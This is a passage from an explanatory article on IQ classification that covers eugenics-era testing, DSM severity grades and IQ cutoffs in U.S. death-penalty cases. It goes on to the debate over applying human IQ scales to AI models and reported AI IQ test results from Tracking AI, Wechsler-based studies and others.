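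Terman (1916), in *The Uses of Intelligence Tests*, thought this a great advantage. He predicted that testing would bring tens of thousands of "high-grade defectives" under state supervision, which would curtail "the reproduction of feeble-mindedness" and reduce crime and poverty. As evidence he cited Goddard's tests of 100 young people from the juvenile court in Newark, nearly half of whom Goddard classed as feeble-minded. Other studies of prisons and reformatories put the share at about 16% to half or more. Terman concluded that "all feeble-minded are at least potential criminals". But he gave no results for law-abiding adults with equally little schooling, so his figures can't separate the effects of low ability from those of poverty or missed lessons.

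Terman also relied on Goddard's study of a family he called the Kallikaks, in which 143 of 480 descendants of one couple were supposedly feeble-minded. The grade had started as a range of test scores, but Goddard's assistants had diagnosed many of these people, including dead ones, without testing them, based on what acquaintances remembered.

Goddard wanted "morons" to spend their lives in segregated colonies, and regarded sterilisation as a stopgap. Many states adopted both measures. A Virginia law of 1924 allowed state institutions to sterilise inmates with supposedly hereditary feeble-mindedness, and the test case was Carrie Buck, a young woman with a recorded mental age of nine. In Buck v. Bell (1927) the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", although Buck's mental age made her a "moron"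 by the definitions of the time. The third generation was her baby daughter Vivian, whom a social worker had described as not quite normal, and who later made the honour roll at school. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. In 1928 Goddard conceded that most "morons" did not need to live in institutions.

Later definitions used IQ, and a committee could again decide who counted as disabled. In 1973 the main American professional association in the field lowered its IQ cutoff from one standard deviation below average to two, which reduced the share of people with an IQ low enough to qualify from 16% to 2.3%.

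The fourth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-IV), which the American Psychiatric Association published in 1994, divided what it called mental retardation into four grades:

| Grade | IQ in DSM-IV |
|---|---|
| Mild | 50–55 to about 70 |
| Moderate | 35–40 to 50–55 |
| Severe | 20–25 to 35–40 |
| Profound | Below 20–25 |

The boundaries were ranges, so a clinician could choose between two grades for someone with an IQ of 53. DSM-5 kept the four names in 2013 but removed the IQ bands. Clinicians now grade severity by adaptive functioning, which is how well a person manages everyday tasks such as communicating, handling money and looking after themselves. The manual's main reason is that adaptive functioning determines how much support someone needs. Two people with an IQ of 55 may need very different amounts of help. The other reason is that IQ tests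 work badly at the bottom of the scale. A person who can do almost none of the items gets the lowest possible score, so clinicians can't use the test to distinguish severe disability from profound disability.

IQ still matters for the diagnosis itself, though the 2022 revision warns against using it as the only criterion.

### A cut-off in death-penalty cases

In the United States, an IQ cut-off can decide whether the state executes someone. In Atkins v. Virginia (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) summarises the Court's reasoning that such people are less culpable and that the threat of execution is less likely to deter them. The Court described the usual clinical criteria (low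 intellectual functioning, limited adaptive skills and onset before 18) but left the definition to the states. Several states set the limit at an IQ of 70. Many defendants in the 27 states with the death penalty score close to 70, according to the ABA Journal.

Freddie Hall, a prisoner in Florida, had seven valid IQ scores between 71 and 80. Florida refused to consider other evidence of disability from anyone without a score of 70 or below. In Hall v. Florida (2014) the Supreme Court rejected this rule, saying that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number". Courts must account for the test's standard error, and if the resulting range reaches 70, they must let the defendant present evidence of adaptive problems. In Moore v. Texas (2017) the Court added that factors such as depression on the day of the test do not allow judges to ignore the lower part of the range. Moore's score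 of 74 had a range of 69 to 79.

Neither decision explained how to combine several scores, which was the question in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Smith, whom an Alabama jury convicted of murder, had IQ scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The 72 had a standard error of 3 points, so his true score could be as low as 69. A federal trial judge called it a "close case" and turned to evidence about Smith's life, including his school record and his difficulty buying groceries. The judge found him intellectually disabled, and an appeals court agreed.

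On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal without answering the question. The one-sentence order gives no vote, but The New Republic infers from the separate opinions that the justices split five to four. The disability organisation The Arc explains that the lower court's ruling stands, so Alabama may not execute Smith. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual Disability Geography and a Life or Death Decision* (2026) notes that states still decide how to weigh several scores.

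Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, thought the lower courts had made a statistical mistake. The bottom of the range around someone's lowest score is one of the least likely values for the true score. Anxiety, tiredness and deliberate failure also lower scores more often than anything raises them, so higher scores should get more weight. Alito would have let courts use a composite score, the median, or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. A court could then reject a claim on IQ alone if the result was above 70. He argued that without such rules, a defendant's life depends on which expert the judge believes.

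Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that no expert in the case had combined the scores by formula, and that all parties agreed the Constitution prescribes no single method. Psychologists look at all the scores and their error ranges, then use clinical judgement, which is roughly what the trial judge had done. Sotomayor also cited the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, which argues that when several scores are far below 100, the true score may be lower still.

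The association attributes this to regression to the mean, which is odd, because the usual correction for regression raises low scores. But composite scores do behave as it describes. Scoring badly on five tests is rarer than scoring badly on one, so the composite is lower than the average. Smith's scores have a median of 74 and an average of 74.6. If every test has a standard error of 3 and the tests all correlate with one another at 0.9, the composite is 73.5, with a 95% interval from about 71 to 76. If they correlate at 0.8, the composite is 72.3 and the interval runs from about 69 to 75, which includes 70. Even Alito's most rigorous method could therefore give an interval that includes 70 or one that doesn't, depending on the correlation between the tests, which no expert calculated for the court.

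Alito is right that the lower end of one score is a poor estimate of a person's IQ. But a better estimate would not settle whether someone is disabled, because the diagnosis also depends on adaptive functioning, and the cutoff of 70 is a convention. Clinical judgement can take this into account, but it makes decisions less consistent. Justice Clarence Thomas, in a separate dissent, wanted to overrule Atkins.

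A month later, on 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the next case, that of Victor Saldaño, who was on death row in Texas and had four IQ scores. Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case in capital case* that experts for both the defence and the state had concluded that Texas could not lawfully execute him. Runnels (2026) reported in *SCOTUS denies intellectual disability claim for Texas death row inmate* that both sides also agreed he should be able to present his evidence to a state court.

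### What grades are good for

Grades make scores easier to communicate. A parent who hears that a child scored 84 may mistake it for a good exam mark, and the label "low average" prevents that. Grades also help institutions make yes-or-no decisions. A school with limited places needs a rule for allocating them, and using a published threshold treats applicants more equally than relying on a teacher's impression.

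The drawback of a threshold at 130 is that children with IQs of 129 and 130 get different labels, though no test can reliably tell them apart, while children with IQs of 130 and 155 get the same one. A school can reduce the harm by retesting children who score close to the threshold or looking at their work. Only about 4% of children score between 125 and 135, so this need not be expensive.

Like the full-scale IQ, a grade does not show how a person's abilities differ from one another. On the WAIS-IV ranges, the "high average" woman in Pearson's report would be "superior" on the verbal index and "average" in working memory. The grade's name also leaves out the norm group. "Very superior" on the WAIS-IV means scoring higher than about 98% of Americans of the same age did when the publisher collected its norms, but someone who hears only the label could easily take it as a description of the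 person's mind.

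## Arguments about applying a human scale to machines

The statement that an AI model has an IQ of 130 can mean three things. It can mean that the model answered as many test items correctly as a person with that score. It can mean that the model has whatever ability the items indicate in people, such as fluid reasoning. Or it can be a prediction that the model will do outside the test what people with an IQ of 130 tend to do, such as learn quickly at school. A century of correlational research links the three in people. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether they are also linked in machines.

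The performance claim is the easiest to check, but it is incomplete without an age group. A program that matched the block-pattern score of the woman in Pearson's sample report would get 105 by the norms for her age but 90 by those for young adults. Testers can solve this by stating which age group they used, but the other two claims are harder to fix.

### Why there is no average machine

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to give their programs IQ tests. The computer scientists Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012) that an IQ score needs a population and that machines don't form one. People belong to one species and resemble each other in most respects, but a machine can show any behaviour that a program can produce, so nobody can say which machines belong in a representative sample. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo called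 the notion of an average machine "ridiculous".

Suppose a publisher sets norms for machines by giving 40 matrix items to 50 language models, which solve 30 each, and 50 chess engines, which solve none. The mean and standard deviation are both 15, so the language models get an IQ of 115. If the publisher adds another 300 chess engines, the same 30 correct answers give an IQ of 140. Neither sample is more correct, whereas a publisher who wants norms for American adults knows whom to include.

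The lack of a population also affects the items. Test makers rank items by difficulty using the share of people who pass them, but a programmer can write a machine that fails the easy items and passes the hard ones. Factor loadings have the same problem because they come from correlations across people. A task that reflects general intelligence in people may reflect only a narrow skill in a machine. For example, completing number series has a high loading on g in people, but a student's short program did it well in 2003. Reading distorted letters presumably has a low loading, but websites in 2012 relied on it to keep machines out.

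Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also pointed out that IQ tests take for granted many things that nearly all people share. In a digit span test, for example, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it. A typical adult manages about seven. According to *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024), working memory shares about half its variance with fluid reasoning, so a long digit span is some evidence that a person reasons well. A one-line program that prints whatever someone types in can repeat a million digits, more than anyone in the norm group. But it can't reason at all, and nobody would expect it to do well at school. The test works for people because almost everyone who takes it can understand instructions, recognise numbers and solve everyday problems. Examiners don't check for these abilities, and the program has none of them.

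A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Gignac and Szodorai compare this limit to human short-term memory. They suggest that AI systems with better memory might also do better on other tasks. Researchers would need data from AI systems to show this, because a correlation between memory and performance on other tasks in people doesn't establish one in machines.

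One reply to the no-population argument is that language models are much more alike than machines in general, so researchers could treat them as a population. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo anticipated a similar reply and answered that any factors found in such a sample would depend on the machines in it, which change quickly. Human norms go out of date by about three IQ points a decade, while norms based on a group of language models might be out of date within a year. The no-population argument does not undermine the performance claim, which uses human norms. But evidence for the other two claims has to come from machines, and it may not stay valid for long.

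### Can a test define intelligence?

A quicker way to justify the ability claim is to define intelligence by the tests. The American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test". This is an example of operationalism, the view that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. If intelligence is the capacity to do well in an intelligence test, any machine that does well in one has it.

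Boring would probably not have accepted this conclusion. He offered his definition as a narrow starting point, to be extended as evidence came in. He also thought that each test measures some special ability along with the common factor, and that only correlations can separate the two. He applied this rule to animals, arguing that learning a maze does not count as a test of intelligence until observed correlations connect it to intelligence. By the same standard, a machine's score on a matrix test does not yet count as a measure of intelligence.

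A later research programme called Psychometric AI tried to solve the problem by requiring many kinds of tests. As Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015) explain in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, the programme treats an agent as intelligent if and only if it does well on all established, validated tests of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. This definition excludes the program that repeats digits, but it is too strict, because some clearly intelligent people do badly on some of these tests. Besold and colleagues give the physicist Stephen Hawking as an example.

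The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), made the more basic objection that operationalism treats a measuring instrument as infallible. If intelligence means passing a test, nobody can sensibly ask whether a device that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for an irrelevant reason. Psychologists routinely ask such questions about people, for example when someone was ill on the day of the test. A definition also cannot establish what a test score predicts, because that depends on what happens outside the test.

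Functionalism offers a better case for the ability claim. On this view, a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour it produces. The material doesn't matter, so a computer could have the same ability as a brain. Block had doubts about functionalism, but he agreed that intelligence doesn't require human mechanisms. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, he wrote, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently from ours.

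Under functionalism, a machine can have fluid reasoning. But a functionalist has to find out whether the machine's internal states play the right roles, and a count of correct answers is only indirect evidence of that.

### Block's lookup table

Block also argued that no behaviour is sufficient for intelligence. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. He imagined programmers listing every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. They might write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. The list is huge but finite, because the number of words is limited and only so many can be typed in an hour.

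When someone types a first sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that start with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that start with all three sentences, prints the fourth sentence from one of them, and so on. It would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

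One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the number of possible conversations is (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition. Another objection is that all programs owe their intelligence to programmers. Block replied that if programmers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it then shows is its own. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argued that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

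The objection about size doesn't apply to IQ tests. Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a harder version of the matrix test, has 36 items, so a list of 36 answers is enough for a perfect score. A machine that used this list would meet the performance claim but not the ability claim. A good score on a fixed set of items therefore can't establish the ability claim by itself. Testers can respond by writing new items, and the more kinds of new items a machine solves, the less likely it is to be looking up answers. Block's argument then becomes much weaker in practice, but it still shows that a score supports the ability claim only when combined with an assumption about how the machine works. Examiners make the same assumption about people, but they have far better grounds for it.

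A prediction about a machine can be correct even if the claim about its ability is false. A machine with a list of 36 answers would be useless for anything else, but Block's conversation machine would do well in every conversation of up to an hour. Block extended the idea to a robot that acts as intelligently as a person in every possible situation. An employer could rely on such a robot even though it has no intelligence.

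### Intelligence and achievement

Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual and cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in a system that uses computational algorithms. Measuring this capacity requires a standardised task that is new to the test-taker and has objectively correct answers. Achievement, by contrast, is what someone has learned to do in a particular field through teaching or practice. An exam for lawyers tests achievement because the candidates have studied for it.

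Digit span also shows the difference between expertise and general ability in people. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who reached spans of 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice. One of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. In a separate study, training people on digits did not improve their memory for letters. A span of 106 is far beyond anything in a norm group, but it shows expertise in remembering digits, not an extraordinary general memory. Practice also raises scores on matrix tests. People who took Raven's advanced test three times solved about two more items each time, and later studies attributed such gains to familiarity and better test-taking strategies rather than better reasoning.

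AI researchers have gone much further, training models on large numbers of matrix problems similar to those in the test. For this reason, and because test items can get into training data by accident, Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that the evidence for intelligence was much weaker. They were judging the systems of early 2024. A machine could still be intelligent under their definition. A mathematical problem that nobody has solved is new to every model, so a model that solves it meets its condition of novelty.

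The distinction is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Vocabulary subtests are not new to anyone in this sense, and they can fairly compare only people who have had similar chances to learn. A model trained on much of the world's published text has had very different chances, and testers who can't inspect that text don't know which items are new to it. An item may also be new while the rule behind it is familiar, so novelty is a matter of degree.

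Novelty matters more for the ability claim than for predictions about work that resembles the training. A model with enough practice on contracts may review them well even if it is not intelligent in Gignac and Szodorai's sense. Predictions about unfamiliar work need more evidence. Gignac and Szodorai would like researchers to check AI test scores against outcomes such as scientific progress or human productivity, as psychologists check IQ against school results. They admit that these outcomes are hard to choose because people use AI for so many purposes.

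### What passing and failing show

A machine with the right ability might also fail a human test. Besold and colleagues therefore asked whether passing is necessary for intelligence, so that every intelligent machine would pass, and whether it is sufficient, so that only intelligent machines would. They had serious doubts about both.

They doubt that a high IQ score is enough to show intelligence in a machine, partly because of the effects of training. People can prepare for an IQ test, but the gain is limited, so a high score is still informative. There is no reason to expect the same limit in a machine, because programmers can build one that does nothing except take IQ tests.

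Passing an IQ test may not be necessary for intelligence, because the test also requires other skills. A person has to understand spoken or written instructions, recognise the symbols and often continue a sequence in the "natural" way without being told what counts as natural. A machine could lack one of these skills and still be intelligent in other ways. Researchers who test animals avoid this problem by using rewards instead of instructions. A machine's low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability being tested, unless the testers know that it could take in the questions and give its answers.

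Psychologists already have special tests for young children and people with disabilities, so they could perhaps design one for machines. Besold and colleagues saw two difficulties. The first is that nobody knows which tasks such a test should include or how to weight them. Reaction time, for example, correlates with intelligence in people, but there is no reason to expect this in machines. The second is that if a machine passed, the designers might be tempted to replace the items with others that are easy for people and hard for machines. The test would then measure how human a machine is, like the distorted-letter tests on websites.

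### A model, a prompt or a whole system

An examiner who tests a person knows who the test-taker is. With AI, the test-taker could be a trained model, the same model with a particular prompt, or a system in which the model can use a calculator, search the web or call on other models. These can get different scores. For instance, a model that makes mistakes in long multiplication may make none when it can run a program to do the calculation.

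*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with people, favours testing the whole system, including the software around the model. This is because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together, the parts may be hard to separate, and the model's results alone don't show how the complete system will perform. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on the software around it, as if people became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system searches the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than how much it remembers. Burnell and colleagues want the people in the comparison group to have the same tools as the AI system.

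No single test-taker suits all three claims. Someone who wants to predict how useful an AI product will be should test the whole system, because that is what people will use. Someone who wants to know about reasoning or memory has to restrict the tools, as examiners do with people. The performance claim can apply to any of these test-takers, provided the report names the model, the prompt and the tools. The report should also give the number of attempts, because an AI system's results can vary widely when it repeats a task, and the best of twenty attempts isn't comparable to a person's only attempt.

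### Scores beyond the human range

At very high scores, all three claims lose their meaning. A deviation IQ of 200 is 100 ÷ 15 = 6.67 standard deviations above average. On a normal curve, about one person in 76 billion scores that high, and the number of people alive is about a ninth of that. No norm group can include such people, so no publisher can find out how many items they would answer, and nobody can study their abilities or follow their careers. Besold and colleagues ask what it would mean for a machine to have an IQ of 524. On the same curve, a score that high has a frequency of about 1 in 10¹⁷⁵, which gives us no information about the machine.

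The tests also run out of items long before this point. A machine that solves all 36 of Raven's advanced matrices has shown that the test is too easy for it. Another machine that could solve much harder problems would get the same score.

Some scales continue beyond the best human result, but the numbers on them may not mean much. *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) gives the example of an AI system that scored 999,990 points in the video game Pac-Man. The best human score was about 266,330 and the average about 15,693. The system scored nearly four times as many points as the best player and about 64 times as many as the average one, but a game designer could change both ratios by awarding points differently.

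Results beyond the human range are easier to interpret when something other than human performance determines the right answer. In Hernández-Orallo's example, a system predicts which patients will develop brain cancer within five years. It could be more accurate than every doctor, and researchers could express its advantage as a number of patients. An IQ above 160 is based only on the assumed shape of a curve, not on an outcome like this.

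### The values attached to IQ

A different kind of criticism concerns the history of the concept of intelligence. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, argues that people have long used the concept to justify the power of some groups over others, including men over women and colonisers over the colonised. The sterilisation of Americans whom doctors had classed as feeble-minded is part of the same history. Cave thinks this legacy still affects debates about AI. People who equate intelligence with dominance will be more inclined to fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person.

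The choice of tasks also involves value judgments. When developers try to raise a model's IQ score, they adopt the test makers' choice, whether or not it suits the people who will use the model.

Defenders of human comparisons reply that people need a familiar reference point. A score of 70% on an AI benchmark means little to someone who doesn't know whether most adults would get 30% or 95%. Burnell and colleagues regard human abilities as a key reference point because people are the standard that general AI is supposed to match. They propose reporting, for each of ten abilities, the share of a described sample of adults that a system outperforms. They admit that researchers still have to show how these results relate to performance on real tasks. Even Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought the ideas behind IQ tests were a better basis for evaluating AI than games such as chess.

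Cave's criticism is a reason to be careful with a number that many people take as a measure of someone's overall worth or potential, though it doesn't show that any particular test result is wrong. The reply is a good argument for comparing machines with people, but not for expressing the comparison as an IQ. "The model solved more of these matrix items than 98% of the adults in the sample" conveys the same performance as an IQ of 130, and readers are less likely to assume that the model has the abilities or prospects of a person with that score.

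## Results of giving human IQ tests to AI models

The July 2026 headlines about an IQ of 136 came from Tracking AI, a website that gives AI models two sets of matrix puzzles and converts the number of correct answers into an IQ. University and company researchers have also given models broader tests, including parts of the Wechsler scale. The best scores have risen a lot since 2024, but the testing methods vary in quality, and many models do far better on some types of question than on others.

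### Tracking AI's two sets of puzzles

Early in 2024 Maxim Lott, who runs Tracking AI, showed several models the pictures from matrix tests, and they all failed. ChatGPT-4 sometimes applied the right logic to a picture it had misread, so Lott described the puzzles in words instead. In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), he wrote that he wanted the descriptions to allow a clever blind person to draw each puzzle.

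The puzzles came from Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, an online test with 35 items and a 25-minute limit. Each correct answer earns one point, and the test gives IQs only between 85 and 145. ChatGPT-4 took it twice and averaged 13 correct answers, which converts to an IQ of 85. Lott noticed that each correct answer added three IQ points at this end of the scale, and he used that rate to calculate scores below 85 for weaker models. Random guessing produces about six correct answers and a score of 63.5. Claude 3, which Anthropic released that week, was the first model to score above 100.

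These early scores compare people and models on different tasks. People look at pictures under a time limit, while the models read descriptions in which Lott had already identified the shapes and their positions. Mensa Norway also warns that the test is no substitute for a professional test of human IQ.

Anyone can read the public puzzles, so Lott added a second set and kept it offline. The blog post *Fifty-eight — LLM Numerial IQ Test* (junyu33, 2026) describes this set as private and from a Mensa member. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported that OpenAI's o1 solved 25 of the 35 public puzzles and kept its lead over other models on the offline set.

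| Date | Model | Public set | Unpublished set |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | ChatGPT-4 | 85 | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| September 2025 | Best models | about 140 | about 125 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 145 or 150 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 136 |

The o3 scores come from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. o3's training data may have contained the public puzzles or their answers, which could explain the 20-point gap. But CryptoSlate has described the unpublished set as harder. If the conversion to IQ doesn't fully allow for the added difficulty, models would score lower on that set even if they hadn't trained on the public puzzles.

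The September 2025 figures, from Jaš's *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (2025), are rough. Jaš puts the best public score of May 2024 at about 80, although Claude 3 had passed 100 two months earlier. He also projects a public score of 170 for September 2026, but Mensa Norway's scale stops at 145. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* also reports a score above that maximum. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) gave the vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro 145.

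### GPT-5.6's score of 136

*AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet ETtoday, reports the July 2026 results for the unpublished set. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 136, as did versions that work from pictures. Claude 5 Fable scored 130, while GPT-5.6 Luna Max and Claude 4.8 Opus scored between about 117 and 123. No model had passed 130 on this set before. OpenAI has since released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

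The result for the picture versions is a large change from a year earlier. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) listed GPT-4o at 63 when it worked from images on the public set, a score no better than guessing.

Some of the press coverage got the percentages wrong. 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026) called 130 the starting line for genius and claimed that only about 1% of people reach it. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% do. Mensa accepts the top 2% (Mensa Norway, *IQ testing*), which corresponds to an IQ of about 131. The headline's claim of outscoring 99% of people is right for a score of 136, but only for solving matrix puzzles.

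It is harder to check whether GPT-5.6's performance justifies a score of 136. An unpublished set of puzzles needs its own norm group, and ETtoday describes none. Its report also omits the number of puzzles, the number GPT-5.6 solved and the margin of error. The rise from o3's 116 is good evidence of progress if Tracking AI used the same puzzles and the same score conversion both times, but GPT-5.6's exact position on the human scale is much less certain.

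Another website, AI IQ, publishes numbers that are easy to confuse with Tracking AI's. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) reported that the site's founder, the engineer Ryan Shea, converts results on 12 AI benchmarks into IQ points. The models don't take an IQ test, so a 136 there would be a different measurement from a 136 on Tracking AI.

### The UC Irvine study

A team led by Sherif Abdelkarim of the University of California, Irvine, tested a wider range of abilities in *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models* (Abdelkarim, Lu et al., 2025). They gave 18 models a self-scoring IQ test from 1996 with 14 types of verbal, numerical and visual questions. They set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero so that it would give its most likely answer.

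*Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports estimated IQs from 89 to 131 for AI models. The smallest models, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored between 89 and 110, and the largest scored between 111 and 131.

The best models scored about 125 on text items but only about 103 on visual ones. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly and 53% of the numerical ones. No model solved more than 20% of the items that involved finding a missing number, and none solved any that involved counting shapes hidden in a larger figure. It would be very unusual for a person with an IQ of 131 to fail every item of one type.

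Scores also changed with the instructions. Microsoft's Bing Chat offered creative, precise and balanced modes that all used the same underlying model. The creative mode scored up to 132, and the balanced mode did worst. In another experiment, one model answered, a second criticised the answer and a third suggested a revision. Small models improved when a large model was the critic, but large models got worse with a small critic.

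The study came out in August 2025 and Petrova's article in June 2026, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Claude 3 from early 2024, so these results don't show what current models can do. Models already had different weaknesses by May 2025. In *IQBench* (2025), which used new questions modelled on human IQ tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 88% of the number series, but only 18% of the three-dimensional spatial items and 14% of one set of anagrams.

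### Wechsler tests for language models

In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT verbal subtests from the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale and described the results in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*. He had expected the Vocabulary subtest to be easy for a program trained on so much text. On that subtest, defining "gadget" as a thing like a phone earns one point, and mentioning a small tool with a specific purpose earns two. ChatGPT's answers earned the full two points, and it also reached the maximum on the Similarities and Information subtests. Thompson (2021), in *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)*, a list updated until 2025, gives ChatGPT's verbal IQ as 155.

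Later researchers tried more of the scale. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), they turned items from the fourth edition (WAIS-IV) into prompts. They left out the Processing Speed subtests because they saw no way to stay close enough to the standard procedure. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, used the same approach with six models that were current in 2024. Clinical psychologists marked the answers, with these results:

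| Model | Verbal Comprehension | Working Memory | Perceptual Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

The Working Memory scores mean little because the digits stay in the prompt while the model answers, whereas a person has to hold them in mind. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at or near the bottom of the scale on Perceptual Reasoning. Scores could differ widely even between closely related subtests. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, reached the maximum on general knowledge but only the 9th percentile on Vocabulary.

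Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote 428 new items to test newer models on such tasks, some much harder than the Wechsler items. Three of the nine subtests resemble the visual tasks that the 2024 models failed. A fourth presents the balance-scale problems in words.

| Task | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing scales, in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| Balancing scales, in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
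| Completing patterns | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |

Each item in the pattern task has five options, so guessing would score about 20%, and the oldest model's 29% is not reliably better. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues concluded that the models have a built-in bias towards language and that their ability to organise what they see has "remained largely stagnant". Their own figures for the newest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, don't fit this conclusion well. It does equally well whether the scales appear in words or in pictures, and its score for finding missing parts is 26 points above the oldest model's, so a bias towards language may have slowed progress on visual tasks but didn't stop it.

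These percentages can't be converted to IQs because the paper doesn't report how people score on the new items. The newer models have largely overcome the failures of 2024, but how they would rank among people in visual reasoning is unknown.

### A contradiction produced by scoring

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on four of the broad abilities in CHC theory. The abstract reports IQs from 85.0 to 121.4 but accuracy "approaching zero" on knowledge questions. Reddy argued from this mismatch that human frameworks are fundamentally incompatible with language models.

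The scoring is a much more likely cause. Reddy marked each answer in two ways. An exact-match rule gave a point only if the answer was identical to the expected one, so a model that answered "The capital of France is Paris" would get nothing if the answer key contained only "Paris". A language model also judged whether each answer contained the right idea. On quantitative questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 98% with the judge but 30% by exact match. A model can produce a gap like that just by writing in full sentences.

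On the knowledge questions, however, the results table shows the reverse of the abstract's first claim. Every model has an exact-match accuracy of 100%, while the judge gave the same answers only 25% to 62%. An answer identical to the correct one must contain the right idea, so the two scores can't both be right. Either the judge rejected many correct answers, or the exact-match program accepted wrong ones, perhaps because of a fault in the answer key. Treating every answer as a coin toss, Reddy calculated that eight models would all get 50 out of 50 only once in 10¹²⁰ attempts, and took this as evidence against the whole framework. But eight perfect scores would be unsurprising if the questions are as easy as the one about Paris.

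The IQs are doubtful too. The conversion requires a human mean and standard deviation, and Reddy doesn't state which people supplied them. Four of the eight IQs are exactly 85, 100 or 115, which would be a remarkable coincidence if they came from real raw scores. The judge scored GPT-5 above Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities, yet GPT-5's IQ is 100.0 and Gemini's is 121.4. A second statistical method gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an IQ of 80.7. The scoring is too inconsistent for the study to show whether human frameworks suit language models, though it does show that exact matching is a bad way to mark open answers.

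### Why one total misleads

Because people's subtest scores correlate, someone with a high full-scale IQ usually does at least fairly well on every subtest, and probably on similar tasks outside the test. This pattern did not hold for the 2024 models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three Wechsler indexes were 145, 145 and 81, which add up to 371. A person with indexes of 124, 124 and 123 has the same total and the same average, 123.7. If each pair of indexes correlates at 0.6 in people, the average of three has a standard deviation of

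15 × √((1 + 2 × 0.6) ÷ 3) = 12.8

so both profiles convert to an IQ of 100 + 15 × 23.7 ÷ 12.8, or about 128. This isn't an official Wechsler score, which would need more subtests, but publishers' norm tables make the same kind of adjustment.

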